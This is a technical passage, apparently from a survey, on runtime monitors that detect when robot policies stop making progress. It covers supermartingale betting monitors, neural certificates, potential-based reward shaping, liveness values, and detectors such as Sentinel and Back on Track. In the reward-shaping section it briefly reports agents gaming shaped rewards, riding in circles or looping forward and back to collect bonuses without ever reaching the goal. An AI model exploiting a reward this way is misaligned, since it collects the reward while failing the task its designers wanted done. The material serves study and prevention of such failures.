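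To limit this loss, Giacobbe and colleagues keep part of the starting capital in reserve and regularly open new accounts with it. In some of their experiments, the monitor opens an account every 256 observations, and the first three receive 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of the capital. Suppose the slip probability jumps to 0.75 at step 600. The third account, opened at step 512, has lost little by then. Although it has to grow from 1/12 to 20, it triggers the alarm about 35 steps after the jump instead of 75. Ville's inequality still applies, because opening an account only moves capital the monitor already had.

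If the engineer knows only that the position cannot become negative, they can validly set the constant $B$ to the current position and leave $\varepsilon$ out of the score. At position 5, a slip then scores only 0.002, and an alarm at a slip probability of 0.75 takes about 3,000 steps even with the highest possible stake. Slip probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 violate the certificate but no longer produce a positive average score, so the monitor cannot reliably detect them.

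The choice of $V$ matters just as much. For the healthy door policy, $V$ stays at 10 until the door opens. Each second with the door closed scores $1/9$, so with a stake of 1 the wealth after $t$ such seconds is $(10/9)^t$. It passes 20 at second 29, which raises the alarm. A 29-second timeout would raise the alarm at the same moment, with the same false-alarm rate of $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. Betting improves on a timeout only if $V$ changes during the attempt, as it does when $V$ is the remaining route.

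### Choosing the stake

A stake of 0.5 is too high for weak violations. If the slip probability is 0.28, the robot violates the certificate's condition, but the monitor's wealth still shrinks in a typical run. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore set the stake to the value that would have earned the most on past scores. If those scores were not positive on average, the stake is zero, so the monitor loses no wealth on healthy steps.

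The monitor can weight all past scores equally, favour recent ones, or favour those from states near the current one. Equal weighting reacts slowly when a fault begins late. In one synthetic benchmark, healthy steps have an average excess of −0.02 and faulty ones +0.05. If the fault begins after 8,192 healthy steps, the sum of the scores turns positive about 3,300 steps later, and the monitor hardly bets until then. For late faults of this kind, the median delay was 3,204 observations with equal weighting and 575 with the best setting that favoured recent scores.

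Nearby states are more informative when the fault is tied to a location, such as a wet patch of floor that the robot crosses once an hour. The monitor can then combine its few observations from that patch and ignore the thousands of healthy ones in between. Since nobody knows which kind of fault will occur, the monitor can split its capital among several weightings. With $K$ equal shares, one share must grow $K$ times as much to trigger the alarm alone, which adds only $\log K$ to the required log-wealth.

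### How the monitor performed

Giacobbe and colleagues ran each fault 50 times with $\delta = 0.05$. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations. *Building* is a heating controller, *Tanks* is two connected water tanks, and *LQR* is a standard controller that brings a moving mass to rest.

| Fault | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
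|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, bursts in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, bursts in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| LQR, 5% weaker control | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| LQR, 20% weaker control | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Over all 18 faults in these three systems, the monitor that gave more weight to nearby states raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for equal weights and 28.2% for the monitor that favoured recent scores. In Building and Tanks, the condition fails only in some regions and holds by a wide margin elsewhere, so the failures are hidden unless the monitor separates the regions. These two systems are also less relevant to progress than they look, because their certificates may rise by up to 0.04 and 0.07 per step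 on average. An alarm there means that the certificate's value rose too fast, whereas an alarm for a ranking supermartingale would mean that it fell too slowly.

The weakest LQR fault violates the condition at every single step, and the monitors still missed it in most runs. A theorem in the same paper explains why weak violations take so long. If the average score is at least $\mu$ and no score exceeds 1, a monitor with capital $\rho$ and a suitable constant stake raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

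$$N \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\mu^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\rho\gamma}$$

observations. With $\rho = 1$ and $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$, an average score of 0.5 requires 192 observations and an average score of 0.01 about 480,000. These are guarantees, and typical delays are shorter, but halving the size of a violation roughly quadruples the wait. The control experiments ended after 32,768 observations at the latest.

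Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of neural controllers and neural certificates under 48 disturbances. The monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, and the other two each did so in about 11%. When the researchers required the certificate's value to fall faster on average, the alarm rates on the same trajectories rose to between 72% and 81%. However, nobody had verified that the certificates were valid in these modified simulations even without a disturbance, so some alarms may reflect certificates that were invalid from the start.

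### What an alarm says about the robot

An alarm from the betting monitor is evidence that $V$ is not falling as fast as the certificate requires. Whether the robot will still arrive is a separate matter. The average journey times below follow from the hill robot's step probabilities:

| Hill strength $a$ | Slip probability at position 5 | Average change per step at position 5 | Certificate's condition | Average journey in steps |
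|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.005 | holds | 1,800 |
| 0.0625 | 0.31 | −0.00375 | fails on the hill | about 1,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.001 | fails on the hill | about 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.005 | fails on the hill | more than $10^{40}$ |

At $a = 0.2$, the robot advances on average everywhere, even at the steepest point. Its position is still a ranking supermartingale, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ instead of 0.005, so the robot reaches the target with probability 1. The monitor will nevertheless almost certainly raise an alarm on the way across. Ville's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits alarms only while the certificate's condition holds, and here the condition fails. If the contract requires only "eventually reach the target", the alarm is false, because the execution would have met the contract.

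The same alarm becomes useful with a deadline of 2,000 steps, because the robot nearly always meets that deadline on flat ground and nearly always misses it at $a = 0.2$. An engineer who wants alarms about missed deadlines should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ based on the time allowed, rather than on the fastest decrease in the ranking function the healthy system can achieve.

At $a = 0.5$ the robot climbs to about position 6, where slips and forward steps balance, and stalls there. It still reaches the target with probability 1, since a long enough run of forward steps will eventually occur, so even a perfect verdict on the eventual obligation would be "satisfied". The betting monitor detects the stall in about 32 steps, starting from a wealth of 1 and with the slip probability of 0.5 found at position 6.

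### Checking ahead of the robot

Both monitors detect a violation only after the robot has taken the bad steps. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead computes, at each step, a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, and verifies the certificate's conditions throughout that region. It needs a model of the system and bounds on the policy's possible actions, but not access to the policy.

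The method saves work because a robot visits only a tiny part of its state space. If a verifier uses 100 grid points along each axis, it must check $100^6$, or a trillion, points for a system with six state variables, whereas monitoring a single path requires checking only about 100.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. A conventional tool verified a small neural certificate, with two layers of 8 units, in 50 seconds, but gave no answer within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. For the larger certificate, it found violations in 5 of 323 test runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

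A longer lookahead finds more violations partly because it checks a larger region, and the satellite may never enter the part where the certificate fails. The experiment also tested only safety, using a certificate meant to show that the satellite stays within a permitted area. The researchers expect the approach to work for Lyapunov functions too, and they leave random systems for future work.

### Reusing a certificate after a change

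A wet floor in one room may invalidate the certificate for the whole building. Training and verifying a new neural certificate takes a lot of computation. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of the old guarantee still holds.

They use *reach-avoid certificates*, which suit subtask contracts better than ranking supermartingales because they allow some attempts to fail. Such a certificate $C$ proves that, with probability at least $\rho$, a policy reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. It must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ at every unsafe state. Outside the target, it must fall by a fixed amount on average wherever it is below $1/(1-\rho)$. This works because, by the inequality behind the betting monitor, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never grows on average reaches $1/(1-\rho)$ with probability at most $1-\rho$.

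Suppose the dynamics change in a known set of states $X_?$, in some unknown way. Lutz and colleagues prove that the best guarantee the old certificate can still give is

$$\min\Bigl(\rho,\ 1 - \frac{1}{\inf C(X_?)}\Bigr),$$

where $\inf C(X_?)$ is the lowest value of the certificate on the changed states. If this value is below 1, no guarantee survives. In their example, a warehouse robot has one neural policy for each stretch between rooms, and the policy from room 4 to room 5 has a certified success probability of 0.88. An obstacle then appears in room 2. The certificate is never below about 3.3 there, so a success probability of 0.70 remains certified. The robot enters room 2 so rarely on this stretch that even the worst possible behaviour there costs no more than that.

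The calculation took about a thousandth as much computation as a full recertification. The figure of 0.70 is a worst case, and the policy may still succeed 88% of the time. But if the subtask contract requires 0.85, the engineer can no longer rely on the old proof. The method also requires knowing where the change is. A betting alarm alone doesn't provide this, because it shows only that the condition failed somewhere along the run.

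### Finding a certificate for a policy that sees images

All of these methods require a certificate, which many learned policies lack. The usual way to obtain one is to train a neural network as a candidate, use a verifier to search for states where the certificate's conditions fail, and retrain the network on those states until the verifier finds no more. This can fail because the policy is not good enough. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes how engineers then retrain the policy and try again without clear guidance on what to improve.

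Many methods also scale poorly with the number of state variables, because they check a dense grid or sample of states that grows exponentially with that number. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) finds that learned certificates work well for deterministic systems with few variables but perform poorly when the system is random and the robot must track variables it cannot observe directly.

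A camera makes both problems worse. Verification tools for neural controllers typically take a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and compute which states the controller could reach from them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that these tools cannot be applied directly to a controller that reads images, because the verifier would also need the image the camera produces in each state. Even specifying the certificate is hard. "The gripper is 5 centimetres from the handle" is a simple condition on positions, but *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that such properties are much harder to define in terms of pixels.

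One way around this is to train a second network that compresses each image into a few numbers and predicts how they change. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans robot movements in such a compressed space and gives probabilistic safety guarantees for tasks that include picking and placing objects, but it does not certify progress. A proof about the compressed model may also not hold for the robot. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) shows that a model can predict the next physical state perfectly and still yield a misleading stability certificate, because the certificate also depends on the other learned numbers in the model.

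Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of a system, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to learn a ranking supermartingale reliably, or even to check a given one, because the system may depend on a rare transition to make progress. If the robot escapes from a certain state with probability $\eta$ per step, observing the escape with probability $1-\delta$ takes at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\eta)$ samples. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 3,000 samples when $\eta = 0.001$ and about 3 million when $\eta = 10^{-6}$. A known lower bound on the transition probabilities solves the problem, but Fischer's monitor requires the same bound, and nobody has one for a neural network.

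Reinforcement learning may make candidates easier to obtain. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy meets its obligation with probability 1, its expected future reward, under a suitable reward function, can be converted into a certificate. They tested this on small grid worlds, where they could compute the expected reward exactly and check every state.

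For the door policy, an engineer could define $V$ as the angle the door still has to turn and read it from the hinge sensor, so the monitor would not need to process images. But whether the angle shrinks on average depends on how the network responds to every image it might receive. Without a proof that the angle shrinks on average, Ville's inequality gives no bound on how often healthy attempts trigger the alarm.

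## Potentials and value functions as progress measures

A monitor can use the hinge angle even if nobody can prove that it keeps improving. A *potential* $\Phi$ is any number attached to states as a measure of closeness to the goal, here with higher values for closer states. Since a potential may get worse for a while on a healthy attempt, the monitor should demand improvement only over a longer stretch. The simplest rule tracks the best value so far, $B_t = \max_{i \le t} \Phi(s_i)$, and raises an alarm at step $t \ge W$ if

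$$B_t - B_{t-W} < \varepsilon,$$

that is, if the best value has not improved by $\varepsilon$ within the last $W$ steps.

This monitor is an inactivity timer that resets only when the potential reaches a new best value, which can happen only a limited number of times. If the potential can rise by at most $R$ in total, the robot must finish or trigger an alarm within about $WR/\varepsilon$ steps. The monitor therefore flags a robot that keeps pushing the door ajar and losing its grip, unless each push opens the door further than the last.

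### A detour round a wall

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left square of this grid and has to reach the bottom right. The black squares are a wall, and each number is the distance to the goal in squares, ignoring the wall.

$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
8 & 7 & 6 & 5 & 4\\
7 & 6 & \blacksquare & 4 & 3\\
6 & 5 & \blacksquare & 3 & 2\\
5 & 4 & \blacksquare & 2 & 1\\
4 & 3 & \blacksquare & 1 & 0
\end{array}$$

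The robot steps right, climbs four squares, crosses above the wall and comes down on the other side. This 12-step route is a shortest one, but the distance rises from 3 to 7 during the climb. The robot reaches distance 3 at step 1 and doesn't get below 3 until step 10. With $\Phi$ as minus the distance and $\varepsilon = 1$, the monitor raises a false alarm on this run for any $W$ below 9.

A longer window avoids the false alarm but delays the alarm on a robot that presses against the wall from step 1 onwards. The taller the wall, the longer both must wait:

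| Squares to climb | Shortest route | Smallest $W$ without a false alarm | Alarm if stuck at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 steps | 9 | step 10 |
| 10 | 24 steps | 21 | step 22 |
| 20 | 44 steps | 41 | step 42 |

The engineer has to choose $W$ for the worst detour in the building, so every other stall takes that long to detect. These values also leave no slack, so a single pause on the detour would trigger the alarm.

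Raising $\varepsilon$ makes the monitor stricter about slow progress. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $W = 9$, a robot on the small grid can take up to 36 steps without an alarm. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the healthy run needs $W = 10$, and the limit falls to 20 steps. With $\varepsilon = 4$ and $W = 12$, the robot has to cover the whole distance within one window, so the monitor is a 12-step timeout. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, sensor noise alone can produce new best values.

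A better potential removes most of the trade-off. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) recommends measuring distance by the number of actions the agent still needs. On the grid, that number falls from 12 to 0 without rising, so $W = 1$ is enough. However, computing it requires a map, and the potential will be wrong again if the map shows a locked door as open.

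Straight-line distance also misleads policies during training. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot that pressed against the nearest wall of a small maze when its reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal. By the published coordinates, getting round the first wall means walking 40 centimetres sideways, which raises that distance only slightly, from 1.90 to 1.94 metres. The developers instead rewarded progress along ten waypoints on the known route. Another remedy is to penalise states near the trap, but *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) warns that a fixed penalty can create new traps.

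### Rewards for getting closer

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. If the only reward comes at the goal, an untrained policy may never reach it, so engineers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of this practice. A simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

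An example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how a bonus for forward progress can keep an agent from reaching its goal. A cyclist moves along a chain of four positions that ends at the goal. Each move costs 1 point, and arriving earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a step forward worth 2 points, while a step back still costs 1. Each trip forward and back therefore earns 1 point, so the cyclist earns the most by repeating it forever and never arriving.

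Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, at most 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step it comes later. Over a run of $T$ steps, every potential except the first and last cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the resulting sum:

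$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In Klassen's example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 per position, so a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. Going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did without shaping.

Ng and colleagues proved that this form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged for any potential. It lowers the expected return of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so their ranking stays the same. They also proved that any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless more is known about the system.

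A monitor that adds up gains over the last $W$ steps and ignores losses can count the same progress more than once. If a door opens by 10 degrees, falls shut and opens by 10 degrees again, the monitor records 20 degrees of progress, although the door has never been more than 10 degrees open. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes a partial fix used in training, where the agent received early rewards near the goal only once per place and only while its distance to the goal was falling. Even then, a longer route could earn slightly more than a short one.

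### Why a good shaping potential can be a poor alarm

Under the theorem by Ng and colleagues, even a useless potential, such as distance through the wall, doesn't change which policies are best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice of potential does affect how fast a policy learns. A learner can make up for a misleading potential over thousands of attempts, but a monitor has to judge a single attempt while it is still running.

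The sign of the shaping reward cannot serve as an alarm either. Let $\gamma = 0.99$ and let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the door in metres. A robot that stands still 10 metres from the door receives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = +0.1$ at every step. The guarantee also requires a potential of zero in every state that ends an attempt, so a crash that ends the attempt 3 metres from the door earns $+3$. In both cases the sum of the shaping rewards over the whole run does not affect which policy is best, but a monitor that checked for negative rewards would miss the failure.

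The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews many methods that revise the extra reward during training. An alarm threshold tuned on one version of a potential may not suit the next.

*ValueFormer* (2026) separates the two uses by having one network output a smooth progress value for training and a failure probability for each camera frame. In one run, an outside disturbance caused the robot to skip the lettuce. The failure probability rose to 1.00, while the progress value barely changed.

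### Could anyone finish, or will this policy finish?

The *value* of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the average total reward that $\pi$ collects starting from $s$. The *optimal value* $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from $s$. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing and rewards are not discounted, $V^\pi(s)$ is the probability that $\pi$ finishes from $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest probability of finishing that any policy could achieve.

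Klassen notes that $V^*$ would be an ideal shaping potential because it would make the remaining task easy to learn. However, its level is nearly useless for detecting stalls. If the door policy is scraping at the hinge side of the door, a competent policy could still walk over to the handle, so $V^*$ stays close to 1 while $V^\pi$ is close to 0. If the handle breaks off, both fall to 0.

*CoachSI* (2026) tested two policies that succeeded in 79.2% and 86.2% of short, single-step tasks. Once they had stalled in a long task, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the overall instruction with one for the next step raised the share of continuations that completed the next subgoal by a factor of 4.6, or 10.5 percentage points. Most attempts still stayed stuck, but the same network in the same state can have a different chance of success under a different instruction.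 A value for the running policy therefore has to take its current instruction into account.

A value learned from experts can still reveal a stall if the monitor looks at how fast it changes. Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, trained a network on human demonstrations to predict minus the number of steps an expert would still need. Their monitor raises an alarm if

$$V(s_{t-k}) > V(s_t) - k.$$

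If the expert would have needed 40 steps and, ten steps later, would still need 38, then $-40 > -48$ and the alarm goes off. At expert speed, 30 steps would remain and the two sides would be equal. A healthy policy at half that speed would also trigger the alarm, although in practice Du and colleagues use a statistical test that allows for uncertainty in the predictions. After an alarm, the robot withdraws its arm and tries another approach. This raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot.

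### The liveness value

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of the running policy from recordings, each labeled only as a success or a timeout. Lower values are better. The method starts with a function $l(s)$ that is $-1$ at the goal and $+1$ everywhere else. The minimum of $l$ over a run is $-1$ if the robot ever reaches the goal and $+1$ if it never does, so it expresses the requirement "eventually open the door" as a number.

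The lowest value from state $s$ onwards is either $l(s)$ itself or the lowest value from the next state $s'$ onwards:

$$V(s) = \min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}.$$

This gives every state on a successful run the same value, $-1$, however far away the goal is. To distinguish near from far, Wang and colleagues mix in a little of the worst value, $+1$, at every step:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

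One update with this formula brings any two candidate value functions closer together by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. With the value fixed at $-1$ at the goal, a state $k$ steps earlier on a successful run gets

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

The table shows two short attempts at the door with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first succeeds, and in the second the gripper slips and time runs out.

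| Step | Successful run | Value | Failed run | Value | Value after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approach | −0.31 | approach | 1 | −0.18 |
| 1 | reach | −0.46 | reach | 1 | −0.31 |
| 2 | grip | −0.62 | grip | 1 | −0.46 |
| 3 | pull | −0.80 | slip | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | door open | −1 | door closed | 1 | 1 |

In the successful run, the step before the goal has the value $0.1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$, the one before that $0.1 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.62$, and so on. In the failed run, every value is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$.

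Before the goal, $l(s)$ is 1 and $V(s')$ is at most 1, so the minimum is $V(s')$. For a policy with random outcomes, the formula therefore gives $V(s) = 1 - 2\,E[\gamma^K]$, where $K$ is the number of steps to the goal and $\gamma^K$ counts as zero if the robot never arrives. The value depends on both how likely the policy is to succeed and how quickly it does so. With $\gamma = 0.993$, which Wang and colleagues used in simulation, the value is about 0 both for a state from which the policy always succeeds in 99 steps and for one from which it succeeds almost immediately but only half the time.

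The first three states are the same in both runs, so a network trained on equal numbers of each would learn an average of 0.19 for "grip". That is accurate if the slip was final, but a recording that ends in a timeout doesn't show whether the policy would have succeeded with more time. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second pass, which replaces $l(s)$ with the value already computed from successful runs. For "grip" in the failed run, this gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times (-0.62) = -0.46$. The average over both runs is then $-0.54$, which is far too optimistic if half of all grips end in permanent failure. The second pass thus moves the estimate away from whether the policy will finish and towards whether it has ever finished from a similar state.

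The experiments show both effects. On a simulated task of placing a bowl on a plate, the second pass raised accuracy on frames before a success, where the value should predict arrival in time, from 84% to 98%. It lowered accuracy on frames in timed-out runs, where the value should predict no arrival within the usual time, from 98% to 92%. For folding a cloth, accuracy rose from 30% to 64% on frames before a success and fell from 97% to 92% on frames in timed-out runs.

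When the robot dropped the bowl, the value rose sharply, then fell again as the robot picked it up. When the task was to place a square nut on a peg, the value was already close to 1 at a misaligned grasp, a few steps before the nut slipped out. The value could not predict slips from grasps that looked good. In another run, the value rose at an off-centre grasp, but the nut happened to shift into place and the robot succeeded, so a monitor would have raised a false alarm.

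### A liveness monitor on a robot arm

Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the liveness value as a runtime monitor in *Back on Track*. They tested it with the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten tasks in a simulated kitchen. The model normally succeeds in 98% of attempts, so they varied the starting positions of the arm and objects until success fell to 72.6%. For each task, they recorded 200 attempts under these conditions and trained the value on the outcomes.

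The monitor has three parts that reduce false alarms:

1. Five networks, an *ensemble*, each predict the value, and the monitor takes their mean.
2. The monitor averages the last three of these means, so that a single odd camera frame has less effect.
3. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold that falls over time, $\eta_t = 1/(1 + e^{(t-60)/10})$. The threshold is 0.998 at the first frame, 0.5 at frame 60 and practically zero from frame 120 on. The arm needs this time to leave its starting position, where the value is high even on successful attempts.

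After an alarm, a planner takes over briefly. It takes the policy's proposed next actions, generates many variations and predicts the outcome of each with a second network, a *world model*. It then picks the sequence with the lowest total liveness value, executes the first few actions and returns control to the policy. The planner thus searches for states from which this particular policy can finish.

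Crosby and colleagues ran each of 3,000 attempts twice, once with the monitor and once without, from the same starting state and random seed. The two runs in each pair are identical until the first alarm, so the unmonitored run shows how the monitored one would have ended without intervention. The monitor raised an alarm on 94% of the attempts that would have failed and on 16% of those that would have succeeded. Interventions made 369 failing attempts succeed and caused 102 that would have succeeded to fail, raising the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%.

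Of the 3,000 attempts, 822 would have failed and 2,178 would have succeeded. The two alarm rates then give these approximate counts:

| Without the monitor | Alarm | With the monitor | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | yes | succeeds | 369 |
| fails | yes | fails | 404 |
| fails | no | fails | 49 |
| succeeds | yes | fails | 102 |
| succeeds | yes | succeeds | 246 |
| succeeds | no | succeeds | 1,830 |

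About 1,121 attempts triggered an alarm, and 773 of them would have failed, so about 69% of the alarms were correct. If the failure rate were the normal 2% and the alarm rates stayed the same, only about 11% would be correct.

However, the alarm rates differed greatly between tasks. The monitor intervened in only 5 of 300 attempts to turn on the stove, a task where the policy already succeeded 98% of the time. It intervened in 211 of 300 attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack, although only 141 would have failed. At least 70 (44%) of the 159 attempts that would have succeeded must therefore have triggered a false alarm. Success on this task still rose by 20.7 points.

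The largest gain, 27 points, was on the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy often opened the wrong drawer, and in one run it then put a bowl inside. Every movement was smooth and safe, so only a measure tied to the commanded goal could reveal the failure.

### Detection errors and fallback errors

The monitor missed only 49 of the 555 attempts that still failed with the system running. In another 404, it raised a correct alarm but the planner didn't save the attempt. In the remaining 102, the monitor raised a false alarm and the planner's intervention caused the failure. The planner rescued 48% of the attempts that triggered correct alarms and broke 29% of those that triggered false ones.

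A perfect detector with the same planner would raise success to about 86%, assuming the planner rescued the 49 missed failures at the same rate as the others. The existing detector with a perfect planner would reach about 98%. Most of the remaining room for improvement is therefore in the fallback planner. The only task that got worse was putting the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, where the world model predicted successful grasps that didn't happen and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

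The LatentSafe method uses a fallback controller that tries to keep the robot in states from which the goal remains reachable. Over four tasks, the controller lowered the success rate from 65.2% to 59.2%, while the planner raised it to 80.9%. On the wine rack task, the controller rescued 7 attempts that would have failed but caused 80 others to fail. Crosby and colleagues explain that keeping the goal reachable provides little guidance once the policy has gone off course.

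They also removed parts of their own system, using 100 attempts on each of the same four tasks:

| Version | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.3% | – |
| Threshold fixed at zero | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| One value network | 74.0% | −8.3 |
| Two value networks | 77.8% | −4.5 |
| No averaging over time | 78.0% | −4.3 |
| Planner executes 2 actions instead of 5 | 81.0% | −1.3 |
| Policy alone | 67.8% | −14.5 |

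The effect of the last planner change is small enough that it could be due to chance. The other differences are more convincing, but they are differences in final success, so they don't show how many false alarms each part prevents.

Replacing the liveness value with one that sorts expected completion times into classes lowered the success rate by 13.1 points, more than any other change. With the replacement, the system rescued 152 attempts and broke 120. With the liveness value, it rescued 228 and broke 40, according to the per-task counts. The article's text gives 211 and 38, but those totals don't match its success rates. Both the monitor and the planner use the value, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Crosby and colleagues suspect the planner, because the replacement can still detect failures well.

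On a real arm, Crosby and colleagues tested a different policy that had to open a lunchbox by its cloth lid within 30 seconds. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts, and with the monitor and planner it succeeded in 60% of 50. The monitor raised no alarm in 16 of the 50, and all 16 succeeded. It raised an alarm in the other 34, of which 14 succeeded. Because all 20 failures came after an alarm, they conclude that detection does not limit the result, although an alarm can come too late to help. The attempts with and without the monitor were also not paired, so we can't tell how many of the 34 would have succeeded anyway.

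The 94% in simulation is weak evidence about timing for a similar reason, because failed attempts run until the time limit and give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on 262 simulated failures, all timeouts. A score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. A monitor that measured the time since the arm last moved scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.637 when the comparison used just the early part of each attempt. The 369 rescues are better evidence that many of Crosby and colleagues' alarms came in time.

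A false-alarm rate of 16% was tolerable because the planner made short corrections. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the false-alarm rate at which alarms stop saving time if each one resets the robot. For two strong policies, the limit was only 2.0 to 3.3% of healthy attempts, even with a detector that recognised every failure at the first step. For a weakened policy that failed 58% of the time, the limit was about 10%.

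They also restored saved states from failed attempts and tried different responses from each one. For one policy, 14 of 66 failures contained a state from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted manoeuvre, in which it paused, lowered and released any object it was holding, and retracted its arm. For a weakened version of the same policy, continuing had at least an even chance at some point in 50 of 51 failures, compared with 43 for the scripted manoeuvre.

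## Progress estimated from video and from a policy's activations

A monitor can read the door policy's progress directly from the hinge sensor, but many subtasks have no sensor that measures progress. When a robot pours coffee beans into a bowl, for example, no sensor measures how many beans have landed there. The monitor must instead estimate progress from the camera video, the policy's planned actions, or the policy's *activations*, the numbers its neural network computes as it turns an image into an action. The liveness value is one such estimate and is trained on recorded successes and timeouts, but several other monitors need no recorded failures.

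### Erratic policies and calm ones

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an early monitor of this kind. Sentinel runs two detectors in parallel, one for policies that behave erratically and one for policies that act steadily but make no progress.

The detector for erratic behaviour compares a policy's successive plans. Many recent policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8, each new plan covers 8 moments that the previous plan also covered. For those moments, the two plans should roughly agree if the policy is healthy, but they will conflict if it wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

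Comparing two single plans would be misleading, because the policy draws each plan at random and several different plans may be equally good. The detector therefore samples a whole batch of plans each time and computes a statistical distance $\hat D_i$ between batch $i$ and the batch before it, over the moments they share. It adds up these distances,

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \hat D_i,$$

and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of successful calibration runs finish below it.

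A robot that steadily pushes at the wall beside the door passes this test, because its plans agree with each other. The other detector therefore sends the video so far to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to check whether the robot is failing. Along with a description of the task, the prompt includes the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike.

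The vision-language model GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accepted this delay because calm failures are less urgent. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

On a simulated box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, the action test caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 94% of successful attempts. GPT-4o caught 77% of failures and raised no alarm on 91% of successes, but when given a single image instead of a video, it classified every attempt as a failure. In tests with mostly calm failures, the action test caught 44% of failures. The action test and GPT-4o together caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

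Agia and colleagues also recorded 10 successful and 10 failed attempts by a real robot to push a chair. The action test caught 8 failures and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4o caught 9 and raised none. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. Ten attempts of each kind are too few to rank the detectors. Regardless of sample size, a rule that accepts an alarm from either detector catches every failure that at least one of them catches, but it also raises the false alarms of both.

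### A progress probe, step by step

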